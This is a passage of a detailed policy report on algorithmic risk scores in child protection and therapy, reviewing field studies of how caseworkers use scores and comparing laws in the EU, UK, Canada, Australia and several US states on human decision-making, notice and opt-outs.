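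When the score arrives may also matter. In Douglas County it arrived after the team had decided, when it could only match or differ from their decision, while in the trial it arrived before the main discussion and could still guide it. Neither study tested whether timing matters, so this is a guess, but an agency could easily check it.

Douglas County also ran a randomised trial, which Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman reported in 2025. Eiermann and colleagues say that teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk families and no less likely to close reports on low-risk ones. The trial assigned the score by team and day, so a family that was reported again could move between groups. Grimon and Mills add that this design and disruption from the pandemic left the trial too weak to detect effects on children.

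### A score that only morning teams could see

In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a much larger dataset, about 130,000 records of children on reports to a large county in the western United States between 2020 and 2023. The county introduced its tool in December 2021. Because of a software limitation, teams that met in the morning could see the score, but afternoon teams could not. Here too, a team had an hour for up to four reports, and the model did not use the current allegation.

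The study found small effects. In its fullest analysis, use of the score was associated with an investigation rate about nine percentage points lower for families in the second-lowest and middle of five risk bands, with little change in the others. Some lower-risk families whom teams did not turn away received a less formal assessment instead of a full investigation. The effects faded over time, even though teams opened the score more often. Workers may have already learned what they could from the tool, or they may have stopped caring about the score.

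A finding by Haim and Vaithianathan fits the Douglas County transcripts well. The tool's display coloured each risk band, from green to red. They compared families just below and just above a boundary between bands, whose underlying risk was nearly the same. Most boundaries made no clear difference, but investigations rose at the step from "high" to "very high", where orange turned to red. Workers in this county also apparently paid attention mainly to extreme warnings, and were responding partly to the colour.

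The study's design deserves less trust than its size suggests. The abstract describes a difference-in-differences analysis, which would measure how the gap between morning and afternoon decisions changed after the tool was introduced. But according to the paper's discussion of limitations, this was impossible because unreliable timestamps kept the researchers from telling morning meetings from afternoon ones in the earlier period. After the tool was introduced, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, but without the earlier figures nobody can tell how much of that gap already existed.

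The main estimates compare decisions where a team used the score with decisions where it did not, but team leaders could choose whether to open it. If they opened it mostly for puzzling families, the comparison would show a difference that the score had not caused. Some results also conflict. Children whose teams used the score were less likely to be reported again within two years in one table, but more likely (56% against 51%) in another, which used a smaller sample. Vaithianathan's centre develops such tools, so she had some reason to hope for larger effects than the paper found. The study is weak evidence of what a score does, but the fading is worth taking seriously as a warning to agencies that test a tool for three months and then stop looking.

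### What the Allegheny studies found

Before these studies, most of what researchers knew about workers and risk scores came from Allegheny County. One of the earliest findings came from a technical fault that gave hotline staff there the wrong score for some reports from August 2016 until December 2017. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used the fault to see whether staff would follow a wrong score. Staff decisions generally moved closer to the scores after the tool was introduced, but staff were less likely to go along with a score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault.

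The finding is encouraging but limited. These were calculation errors, and staff could see the same family records, so a score of 19 for a family with almost no history would have looked strange. A flaw in the model itself would be harder to notice. If the model counts malicious reports as signs of danger, a family with many such reports would have both a high score and a thick file, and the file would seem to confirm the score.

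Later studies asked about race. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, took the county's decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 and compared them with an imaginary policy of investigating everyone who scored 15 or more. They found these investigation rates:

| | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
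|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| Score alone (imaginary policy) | 71% | 51% | 20 |

The paper leads with a reduction in the gap from 20 points to 9, but the 20 is what the gap would have been if the score alone had decided, which the county never allowed. Compared with the same office before the tool, the gap shrank by about two points. On these figures, investigations rose for both groups, and slightly more for white children.

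The researchers also watched and interviewed 13 of the county's hotline staff in 2021. One caseworker wanted to close a report on a family with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody and a visit would achieve nothing. Another wanted to investigate a family the tool had marked as low risk because a mother was allegedly withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine for the second time. Many thought the tool overrated the risk for families who had used a lot of public services. Since more of those families are Black, correcting for this narrowed the racial gap whether or not the worker was thinking about race.

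Cheng and colleagues report that the tool was better than the workers at predicting the outcomes it was trained to predict, but they argue that the workers were considering the child's immediate safety as well as the later risk. This difference in aims makes accuracy hard to judge. Also, when a worker closes a report that the tool would have flagged for investigation, nobody learns whether an investigation would have led to a removal.

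In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) compared the racial gap in investigations before and after the tool, using a longer record of nearly 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019. At the start, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report that involved a Black child. The gap narrowed by 3.3 points after August 2016. Among the highest-risk reports, it narrowed by 6 points, the largest drop and 65% of the earlier gap in that group. For most of those reports, the software presets the decision to investigate, so the preset may have narrowed the gap more than the information in the score did. The racial gap also varied less from one call screener to another.

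The two studies disagree about how the gap closed. Cheng and colleagues' figures show investigations rising for both groups, and faster for white children. In Rittenhouse and colleagues' simplest comparison, the rate barely changed for reports with only white children and fell by about four percentage points for reports with a Black child. The studies may differ because Rittenhouse and colleagues count reports from 2010 onward, while Cheng and colleagues count children from 2015 onward. The difference matters to the families concerned, because on one account the tool led to more investigations of white families and on the other it spared some Black families an investigation.

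A before-and-after comparison also captures any other change that affected the two groups differently over the same period. For removals from home, Rittenhouse and colleagues could partly account for this. State law requires an investigation of every report that alleges abuse as the statute defines it, whatever the score, so they used those reports as a comparison group. Relative to those reports, the gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, a result significant at the 10% level. They had no such comparison group for the decision to investigate, and in their year-by-year figures the overall gap in investigations fell when the tool was introduced and then rose part of the way back. Two of the three researchers lead the programme that develops and studies such tools.

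### Judges who override, and doctors who don't

Results from courts are less favourable. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Doleac studied Virginia judges who received a risk score when sentencing. The judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and the judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Part of the reason was that young defendants reoffend more and so score high, but judges were more lenient with them because they thought them less to blame. This leniency would count as a mistake if the judges were assessed only on how well they predicted reoffending.

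According to Cheng and colleagues, Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that judges making bail decisions departed from the tool's recommendations in ways that left Black defendants worse off relative to white defendants than they had been before the tool, and worse off than they would have been if judges had followed the recommendations. In Allegheny County, by contrast, overrides made the racial gap smaller than the score alone would have. The effect of overrides on fairness therefore depends on what the people making them know and whom they are inclined to believe.

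None of these officials deferred blindly to a score. The clearest evidence of automation bias comes from a different kind of tool. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to check its output, and then asked them to diagnose six written cases. All the doctors could choose whether to consult a language model's suggestions. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors whose suggestions had no planted errors.

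That is a large loss for doctors who had just been trained to avoid it. The trial was small, though, and used invented patients on paper, whom the doctors could not examine or question. It also had no group without advice, so it shows how much worse doctors did with wrong suggestions than with right ones, but not whether they would have done better with no model at all. A clinician assessing suicide risk would usually have the patient in the room, but a worker reading a drafted summary at a desk is in a situation closer to that of the doctors in the trial.

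### When worker and tool together beat either alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination tended to do better than either alone where the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

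Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose a tool is right in a share p of cases. A worker who sees its answers rejects a share w of the right ones and corrects a share c of the wrong ones. Together they are right in p(1 − w) + (1 − p)c of cases, which beats the tool alone only if

(1 − p)c > pw.

Take a tool that is right 80 times in 100, and a worker who rejects 5% of its right answers. The worker spoils 4 cases and has 20 errors to find, so catching more than 4 of them is enough. If the tool is right 95 times in 100 and the worker's habits stay the same, the worker spoils nearly 5 cases and has only 5 errors to find, and would have to catch almost all of them. The better the tool, the more selective its overseer has to be. (This counts every error as equally bad, which in child protection it isn't.)

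Workers can probably correct many of a tool's errors and overturn few of its right answers if they have information that the tool lacks. In the Colorado trial they always did, because the model used the family's past and only the team knew the allegation. The workers were aware of this, so they had a sensible reason to depart from the score and some idea of when to do so. Grimon and Mills report that the agency deliberately limited the model's information, partly to remind workers that their own diligence still mattered. In the doctors' trial, the model and the doctor had the same page of text, so a doctor who disagreed with the model could rely only on his or her own reasoning.

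Private information cannot be the whole explanation. Teams in Douglas County and in Haim and Vaithianathan's county also knew the allegation when the model did not, and there the score had little measurable effect. But those studies mostly measured decisions, while Grimon and Mills's Colorado trial measured injuries. The trial also found little change in decisions, and the number of investigations alone would have suggested that the tool had no effect.

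Team decisions are another possible reason, since a colleague may question a score or a hunch that one person would accept alone. However, all three western counties used teams, so teams cannot explain the differences among them. In the Colorado trial, the benefits looked larger with larger teams, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and the county had not assigned team size at random.

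The effect of discussion time is even harder to judge. The Colorado gains were greatest where discussion lasted at least 15 minutes, but teams talk longest about the hardest families, so long discussions may just indicate the cases where help was most useful. Teams in Douglas County took about 12 minutes on average. No study here varied how much time workers had, which is unfortunate because an agency short of staff will cut time first.

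The type of tool probably matters too. A bare score comes without reasons, and the workers in these counties supplied their own, both good and bad. A language model gives reasons with its answer, and a wrong answer with a plausible explanation is harder to reject than a wrong number. A language model can also process the text of the allegation, which might make it considerably more accurate than the models in these studies, which are regressions on old records. Eiermann and colleagues list such tools among the questions their study leaves open. But a tool that used the allegation would remove the advantage the Colorado workers had, which was information the tool lacked. If the model processes the new allegation and the whole file, while the worker reads only the model's summary, the worker has less information than the model used.

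## Which laws and professional rules apply

Legislators had banks, employers and insurers in mind when they wrote most of the rules that apply to AI-supported risk assessment. These rules can require an agency to leave the decision to a person, tell the client about the tool, or let the client decline its use. Many require a human decision, but very few give the client a right to decline. Some rules take effect soon, in Australia on 10 December 2026 and in California and Colorado on 1 January 2027.

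### Rules that require a human decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When relying on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. If the decision uses health data or other sensitive data, the organisation needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

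Lawyers disagreed for years about whether Article 22 is a ban or a right to object. If it is only a right to object, an agency can let software decide every case until somebody objects, and clients who don't know about the software won't object. If it is a ban, the agency must qualify for an exception before software decides any case. The article's wording and position favour a right to object, since it uses the word "right" and directly follows the article on objecting to data processing. But the exception for explicit consent would be almost pointless if software could decide without consent, and the EU's data protection authorities treated the article as a ban in their 2018 guidelines.

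In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice sided with the authorities in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The bureau argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges reasoned that if SCHUFA were right, the bureau would owe the customer no explanation and the lender would not know enough to give one. They also called Article 22 of the GDPR a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting the article as a list of permitted cases, which would fit that reading.

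The ruling matters most for risk assessment when one body computes the score and a worker elsewhere signs it off. National courts decide how much reliance counts as "drawing strongly" on the score. The teams in Grimon and Mills's Colorado trial did not simply follow the score, so a European court would probably find that people were deciding. Allegheny County's high-risk protocol would be a closer case because it presets the decision. The answer might depend on how often supervisors reverse that decision and what they review beforehand.

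Article 22 does not apply where a person plays a real part in the decision. A worker who weighs the score against the file and agrees with it has made a human decision, even if the score was the deciding factor. A separate directive from 2016 covers the police and other criminal justice authorities. It bans solely automated decisions that have adverse legal effects or seriously affect the person, unless a law authorises them and guarantees at least human intervention.

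The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further, because its oversight duties also cover tools that only advise. Under Article 14, developers must build a "high-risk" system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together the articles describe human decision authority fairly well, but neither applies yet because an amending regulation postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates that regulation to 27 July 2026. According to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, the rules for systems listed in the Act's Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027. The 2024 text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems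 already in use comply.

Annex III includes tools that law enforcement bodies use to assess the risk of reoffending, and tools that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits and services. It does not mention child protection. A score used to allocate places on a family support programme probably falls under benefits and services, but one used to decide whether an investigator visits a family's home fits that category poorly, because the family has not applied for anything. Since February 2025, it has also been prohibited to use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. This ban still allows tools that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to criminal activity.

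The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since loosened it. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaced the article with four new ones. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. Software may now make a significant decision alone if the organisation informs the person about it, lets them respond and contest it, and provides human intervention when they ask.

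However, most of the old restriction still applies to health data and other sensitive data. If a decision rests even partly on such data, software can make it alone only with explicit consent, or where there is a substantial public interest and either a contract makes the decision necessary or the law requires or authorises it. Child protection and mental health files contain a lot of health data, so the change makes less difference there. The Act also bars organisations from fully automating significant decisions when they rely on a new legal ground called recognised legitimate interests. The law firm Wiggin notes that this ground covers safeguarding vulnerable people. A charity that relied on it to score families would therefore need a person to make the decision.

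The safeguards depend on whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement", which Parliament left undefined. Any assessment of this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about which cases count as meaningful involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened a consultation on draft guidance on 31 March 2026. The law firm Slaughter and May calls the draft "relatively dense", partly because it has to cover sensitive data separately.

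Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments and covers systems that support a decision as well as those that make one. It sorts systems into four levels by impact, and a person must make the final decision at the two highest levels. Child protection in Canada is mostly a provincial responsibility, so the directive does not apply to most of the agencies that might score a family's risk.

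The United States has no general rule of this kind, but some states have rules for particular fields. Virginia's House Bill 1642, in force since July 2025, covers decisions on bail, prosecution, sentencing, probation and parole. The responsible official must make the decision and cannot base it solely on an AI tool's recommendation. The defence can raise any objection to the tool that the law otherwise allows. A breach would be hard to prove, since a judge who always agreed with the tool could still cite something else in the file as a reason.

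The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* has restricted AI in therapy since August 2025. A licensed therapist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. Each violation can cost up to $10,000. The Act leaves physicians out of its definition of a licensed professional, so these restrictions apply to psychologists but not to psychiatrists.

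Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, gives clients a human review only after a decision has gone against them. Its definition of such a review is the most useful in any of these laws. The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision and training for the task, must consider the primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output". A worker who just clicks "approve" would not meet these requirements. But the client has to ask for the review, and the organisation only has to offer it "to the extent commercially reasonable".

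### Rules that require notice or an explanation

When software alone makes a decision covered by Article 22, the GDPR requires the organisation to disclose this and give meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice explained this requirement in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the explanation must let a person understand which of their data the system used and how. A complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. A mother could then learn, for example, that her household would have scored 14 instead of 17 without two old reports that investigators had dismissed, and she could dispute their use.

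If a worker makes the decision with the help of a score, the GDPR still requires the agency to tell the client what data it uses and why, but does not clearly require it to explain the model. The AI Act will partly address this. From December 2027, Article 26 will require organisations that use an Annex III system to make or assist decisions about people to tell those people that they are doing so. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The start date for Article 86 is less clear because it is outside the chapter on high-risk systems, but it depends on that chapter's classification, so a client could hardly rely on it before December 2027.

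In the UK, the new duty to inform people applies only to solely automated decisions. The police and other law enforcement bodies may withhold this information and the other safeguards where necessary to avoid, for example, prejudicing an investigation or the execution of a criminal penalty. A human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. Someone under supervision might therefore never learn that software made the first decision.

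California's rules are the most detailed on what a client hears beforehand. Businesses must give the notice at or before the point where they collect the data. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, sets out, it must cover:

- the kinds of personal information that affect the output, and how the business uses that output
- what part, if any, a person plays in the decision
- how to opt out, and how the business will decide about people who do
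- how to ask for more information, and the ban on retaliating against people who exercise their rights

According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, the regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. Very few of the organisations that assess people for risk will have to send the notice. The underlying statute, the California Consumer Privacy Act, covers for-profit businesses, not county agencies or charities. A business must also meet at least one of three conditions: have revenue above about $28 million a year, handle the data of at least 100,000 people or households, or earn more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal data. A therapist who sees 25 clients a week at $200 each, for 46 weeks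 a year, takes in $230,000, less than one percent of the revenue threshold.

The duties, including notice, also cover only significant decisions made without human involvement, as the California Privacy Protection Agency confirmed in its replies to public comments. A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A Californian whose case a worker reviews in this way, with a score on the screen, has no right under these rules to know about the score.

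Colorado's law covers organisations of any size, including non-profits. It applies to tools that only assist a decision if their output "materially influences" it, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The law firm ZwillGen points out that Colorado, unlike California, does not automatically exclude decisions that a person reviews. But the firm suggests that an organisation whose staff judged every case independently could argue that the tool had no material influence. An agency has reason to be cautious about this argument, because it would then be hard to justify paying for the tool.

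In Colorado, the initial notice can be as little as a prominent public posting or link near the point of contact. If the decision goes against the client, the organisation has 30 days to describe in plain language what it decided and what part the tool played. It must also explain how to correct wrong data and ask for a human review. The client can correct facts, but the law does not require anyone to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". A father could have a mistaken conviction removed from his record, but the statute does not explicitly require anyone to run the score again.

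Two of the law's exclusions matter particularly in social work and health care. The law does not cover a tool used only to summarise, organise or draft information for human review of administrative processing, or a summary that contains no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. However, what a summary omits can also influence a worker. The law also exempts most health providers covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. They need only give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, which can be included with other paperwork, but they must disclose more when they use a tool to decide who gets financial assistance.

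It is not yet clear how strictly Colorado will enforce these requirements. The governor signed the bill on 14 May 2026 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026), and the attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The attorney general scheduled a public hearing for 26 October (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). The attorney general has also promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that this promise would not bind anyone, and asked for at least a year's delay for businesses (*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). A vague promise of leniency is worse for clients, though, because the law gives them no new right to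 sue and only the attorney general can enforce it.

Enforcement may also have to wait for a court ruling. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reports that the AI company xAI challenged Colorado's earlier AI law, and that the attorney general agreed not to enforce it or any replacement until the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that would override state AI laws if Congress passed it, but the draft does not change anyone's current duties.

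From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's federal Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions they leave to a computer program and what kinds a program substantially helps them make, if those decisions could significantly affect people. They must also list the kinds of personal information the programs use. Because the duty includes tools that assist a person, it is broader than Article 22. But it does not require organisations to tell individual clients, and few people read a privacy policy before a therapy appointment or after a visit from child protection workers. The Act covers private health providers of any size, but not state government departments, which run child protection.

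Canada's directive requires federal departments to give notice before an automated system makes or supports a decision, and to explain the decision afterwards. Virginia's law does not itself require notice, so a defendant may have to find out about the tool on their own before objecting to it.

### Rules that let a client decline

California comes closest to a statutory opt-out from automated decisions, but a business can avoid offering one in two main ways. The rules do not apply if it gives a person real authority over each decision before it is made. If software makes the decision, the business can instead offer an appeal to a person who can overturn it. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* notes that the business must clearly describe how to appeal. A business that does neither must let clients opt out, unless it qualifies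 for a narrower exception. An appeal is a reasonable substitute for opting out of a loan decision, but a poor one for a client who mainly objects to having a model process their history, because the model has already done so by the time they can appeal.

Illinois requires opt-in consent only when a therapist records or transcribes a session and uses AI to support the work. The client must first be told in writing that the therapist will use AI and for what specific purpose, and must then agree. The client can withdraw consent. Accepting general terms of use that include a clause about AI does not count as consent, nor does agreement obtained by deception. A therapist who types notes and has AI summarise them, without recording or transcribing the session, does not need consent under this provision.

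In March 2024, a memo from the White House budget office, M-24-10, required US federal agencies to let people choose a human alternative to AI that affected their rights, where practicable. Its April 2025 replacement, M-25-21, dropped this opt-out and the specific duty to notify people when AI contributed to an adverse decision. Agencies must still provide human oversight of "high-impact" AI and, where appropriate, a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Neither memo bound state or county agencies.

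The most general right in Europe comes from Article 21 of the GDPR, which the UK has kept. A person can object, for reasons specific to their situation, when a public body uses their data for its official tasks or an organisation relies on its legitimate interests. The article expressly covers profiling and applies even if a worker makes the final decision. Once a person objects, the organisation must stop unless it can show compelling grounds that outweigh the person's interests. A child protection agency can often do this by pointing to the child's safety. A programme that offers voluntary help would find it harder, particularly if it could assess the family well without the model.

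Explicit consent under Article 22 of the GDPR allows software to decide alone, but it does not give people a right to refuse a score that a worker then considers. Consent must also be freely given, and a parent who fears losing a child can hardly do that. None of the AI Act, Colorado's law, Australia's notice duty or Canada's directive adds a right to decline.

### What professional codes add

Professional codes cover some of the workers whom these laws miss. The main American professional body for social workers, the National Association of Social Workers (NASW), has a code of ethics that requires informed consent, including an explanation of a service's risks, reasonable alternatives and the right to refuse. Since 2017, the code has also said that social workers should discuss their policies on technology with clients. If a client receives services involuntarily, the social worker should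 explain how far the client can still refuse. The 2021 version does not mention AI, but letting a model score a client without telling the client would be hard to reconcile with the code.

NASW can discipline only its own members, and its code states that a breach does not automatically break the law. The code has more force where a state licensing board writes it into its regulations. It does not bind the agency that bought the tool, and many child protection workers in the US are not licensed social workers.

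Under the 2017 version of the American Psychological Association's (APA) enforceable ethics code, psychologists remain responsible for how they apply and interpret a test, even if an automated service scores it. They normally need informed consent for an assessment. If the law mandates the testing, they do not need consent but must still explain its purpose. The APA's 2025 guidance on AI, which is advisory, recommends telling clients about AI tools, seeking their consent and keeping a professional in charge. Ignoring this advice is not an offence in itself, but a licensing board could treat the guidance as evidence of what a careful psychologist would have done.

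In Britain, the British Association of Social Workers (BASW), a membership body, asks social workers in its guidance to be open with people about generative AI and to check what it produces. In England, the regulator, Social Work England, sets the standards that every social worker must meet and can remove someone from the register. In Kansas, the Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board licenses social workers, psychologists and others. Its regulations bind licensees, who can be disciplined for failures of informed consent. Licensees can learn from such a board's guidance how it is likely to apply its regulations to AI, but a disciplinary case still has to rest on a regulation or statute.

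### A county hotline and a private therapist

In January 2027, the new state law may apply to a Colorado county whose hotline teams can open a risk score, as teams did in the trial there. The law applies to "a person doing business in Colorado", which is an unusual way to describe a county department, but it lists essential government services among the fields it covers. If the law does apply, and choosing whom to investigate counts as a decision about such a service, the county can meet its first duty by posting a prominent notice on its website.

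Families the county investigates will probably get nothing more. The law promises an explanation and a human review after an "adverse outcome", which it defines as losing access to an opportunity or service, or getting it on worse terms. An unwanted investigation takes no service away. A mother who asked for help and had her case closed by the team would therefore have a better claim to an explanation than a mother who was investigated against her wishes. Federal child protection law requires investigators to tell people at first contact what the allegations against them are, but it does not mention scores. No rule lets either mother decline the use of the model, and neither can sue under the new law.

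Moving the hotline to England would change little. The safeguards for solely automated decisions would not apply because the team makes the decision. The family could read a privacy notice and object to the processing under Article 21, but the council would probably answer that the child's safety came first.

If a clinical social worker in private practice in Chicago uses AI to record sessions and draft her notes, Illinois law requires her clients' written consent, which they can withdraw. If she types her notes herself and asks a language model to summarise three years of them before judging a client's suicide risk, the Act requires neither notice nor consent, though the summary may affect her judgement more than a transcript would. She must still make the decision herself and take full responsibility for the AI's output.

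The law is less clear if she buys a suicide-risk score. The Act forbids AI to "detect emotions or mental states", and a model that detects despair in a client's messages seems to do that. She could argue that the ban does not cover a model that uses age, diagnoses and earlier admissions to predict a suicide attempt, because an attempt is an event rather than a mental state. But a score for a named client is not among the Act's examples of permitted support, which mention only the analysis of anonymised data. A cautious therapist would get legal advice before using either model. Her professional code would also require her to discuss the technology with the client, even in a state without an AI therapy law.

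### The three duties by jurisdiction

| Rule | In force on 5 December 2026? | Human decision | Notice | Chance to decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | Yes | Bans solely automated decisions with serious effects, with exceptions | Must disclose and explain such decisions; ordinary privacy notice otherwise | Right to object, which the agency can outweigh |
| EU: AI Act, Annex III systems | No; from 2 December 2027 | Trained overseers with authority to reverse the output | Must tell people about the system; explanation on request after a serious adverse decision | None |
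| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 and UK GDPR | Yes | Human intervention on request; stricter limits for sensitive data | Must inform people about solely automated decisions; ordinary privacy notice otherwise | Right to object, which the agency can outweigh |
| Canada: federal directive | Yes, for federal departments | Person makes the final decision at the two highest impact levels | Before the decision, with an explanation afterwards | None |
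| Australia: Privacy Act | No; from 10 December 2026 | None | In the privacy policy only | None |
| US federal agencies: M-25-21 | Yes | Oversight of high-impact AI; human review and appeal where appropriate | No specific duty to notify the individual | None since April 2025 |
| California | Duties start 1 January 2027 | None required, but human involvement takes a decision outside the rules | Detailed notice before use, larger businesses only | Opt-out, unless the business offers a human appeal or another exception applies |
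| Colorado | No; from 1 January 2027 | Review on request after an adverse outcome, if commercially reasonable | Public notice, then an explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome | None |
| Illinois: therapy | Yes; physicians excluded | Therapist makes therapeutic decisions and approves treatment plans | In writing, if the therapist records or transcribes sessions | Opt-in consent, in the same situation |
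| Virginia: criminal justice | Yes | Official decides; AI cannot be the sole basis | None | None, but legal objections remain available |

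## Dividing the work between the tool and the worker

Few of these laws specify which steps of a case a tool may influence, so each agency has to settle that itself, preferably before it signs a contract. It could prepare in this order:

1. Describe the decision that goes badly now, and ask whether anything simpler than a model would improve it.
2. List every decision in a case from first contact to closure, with the person who makes it and the information that person has at the time.
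3. Choose the tool's role in each decision, which may be no role, and name the person who decides.
4. Run the tool silently on live cases, so that nobody sees the scores, and count how many cases it would flag and how often it would be right.
5. Design the screen and the override rules with the workers who will use them, and ask lawyers who is liable if a worker dismisses a warning.
6. Train the workers, let them report faults from the same screen, and name a manager who can switch the tool off.

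Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee, took several of these steps with a model that predicts suicide attempts. *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* (Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model had been silently scoring patients at the start of routine visits since 2019. The hospital began testing alerts in its neurology clinics in August 2022. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) describes that trial. The team, which included ethicists, designed the screens with neurologists and met the hospital's lawyers about clinicians' liability. The neurologists wanted an easier way to write up a suicide assessment, so the team built them a form. The team expected about 30 alerts a week based on the silent run, and the clinics got about 23.

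### Using no tool at all

Before August 2016, Allegheny County's call screeners had no assessment tool. They had to review a family's records before deciding whether to investigate, but could not get through all of them efficiently. The county's Department of Human Services says that screeners sent almost half of the lowest-risk reports for investigation and closed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. "Risk" in those figures appears to mean the model's own score, so closing a high-scoring report because the new allegation was trivial would count as a mistake.

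The usual alternative is a checklist. About two-thirds of US states use some version of Structured Decision Making, a risk tool that workers fill in by hand. The department objects that such tools have to be short, include subjective items and are prone to errors, and that hardly any agency has tested one on its own families. It cites a comparison from California in which 74.9% of the children whom a model ranked in the top 7% went into foster care, against 50.3% of the same number of children whom the checklist rated highest. Developers of such models ran the comparison, and it tested how well each method ranked children, not whether workers make better decisions with a model. Still, the gap is large enough that an agency using a checklist shouldn't assume its current method is safer.

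A better reason for a small agency to go without a model is that it has too few cases to measure the model's accuracy quickly. Suppose a county receives 1,000 reports a year, and 20 of them end in removal. If a model flagged 11 of the 20, its recall would be 55%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 33% to 77%. The county would need several years of data, or another county's results, to tell whether the tool was good. If the county's main problem is that workers cannot read a thick file in time, a plain one-page history of the family might provide much of the same benefit. Grimon and Mills suspected that the Colorado score helped teams largely by sparing them that reading, although they did not test a one-page history against it.

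### What the tool may do in each decision

For each decision on its list, the agency can leave the tool out or let it sort a queue, flag a case or recommend an action. Sorting a queue changes only the order in which workers open cases, but if reports arrive faster than staff can handle them, it can in effect close the low-ranked ones. For example, if 80 reports arrive each day and staff can handle 70, 50 low-ranked reports will be waiting after a five-day week, and next week's higher-ranked reports will go ahead of them. A maximum waiting time, after which a report goes to the front whatever its score, prevents this.

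A flag draws the worker's attention to something and leaves open what to do about it, while a recommendation specifies an action. A preset is the strongest kind of recommendation because it takes effect unless somebody changes it.

An agency should limit a tool's role according to what the tool predicts. A model that estimates the chance of removal within two years is a poor guide to whether a child is safe tonight, so it should show no output while a screener decides whether to send someone out at once. The same applies when an investigator has to establish whether a father hit his son. The agency can let the tool recommend offering voluntary help, since the family can refuse.

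Allegheny County withholds the hotline score from investigators and later caseworkers. Seeing the score might prompt an investigator to ask about old reports, but an investigator who knew that a family had scored 20 might also mistake a messy kitchen for neglect. The model predicts court-ordered removal, so showing the score to people who can start a removal could make its predictions come true. The county would then lose its best check on the model. The score can still affect removals, because a high score makes a visit more likely and officials seldom remove a child whom nobody has visited.

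### Allegheny's presets

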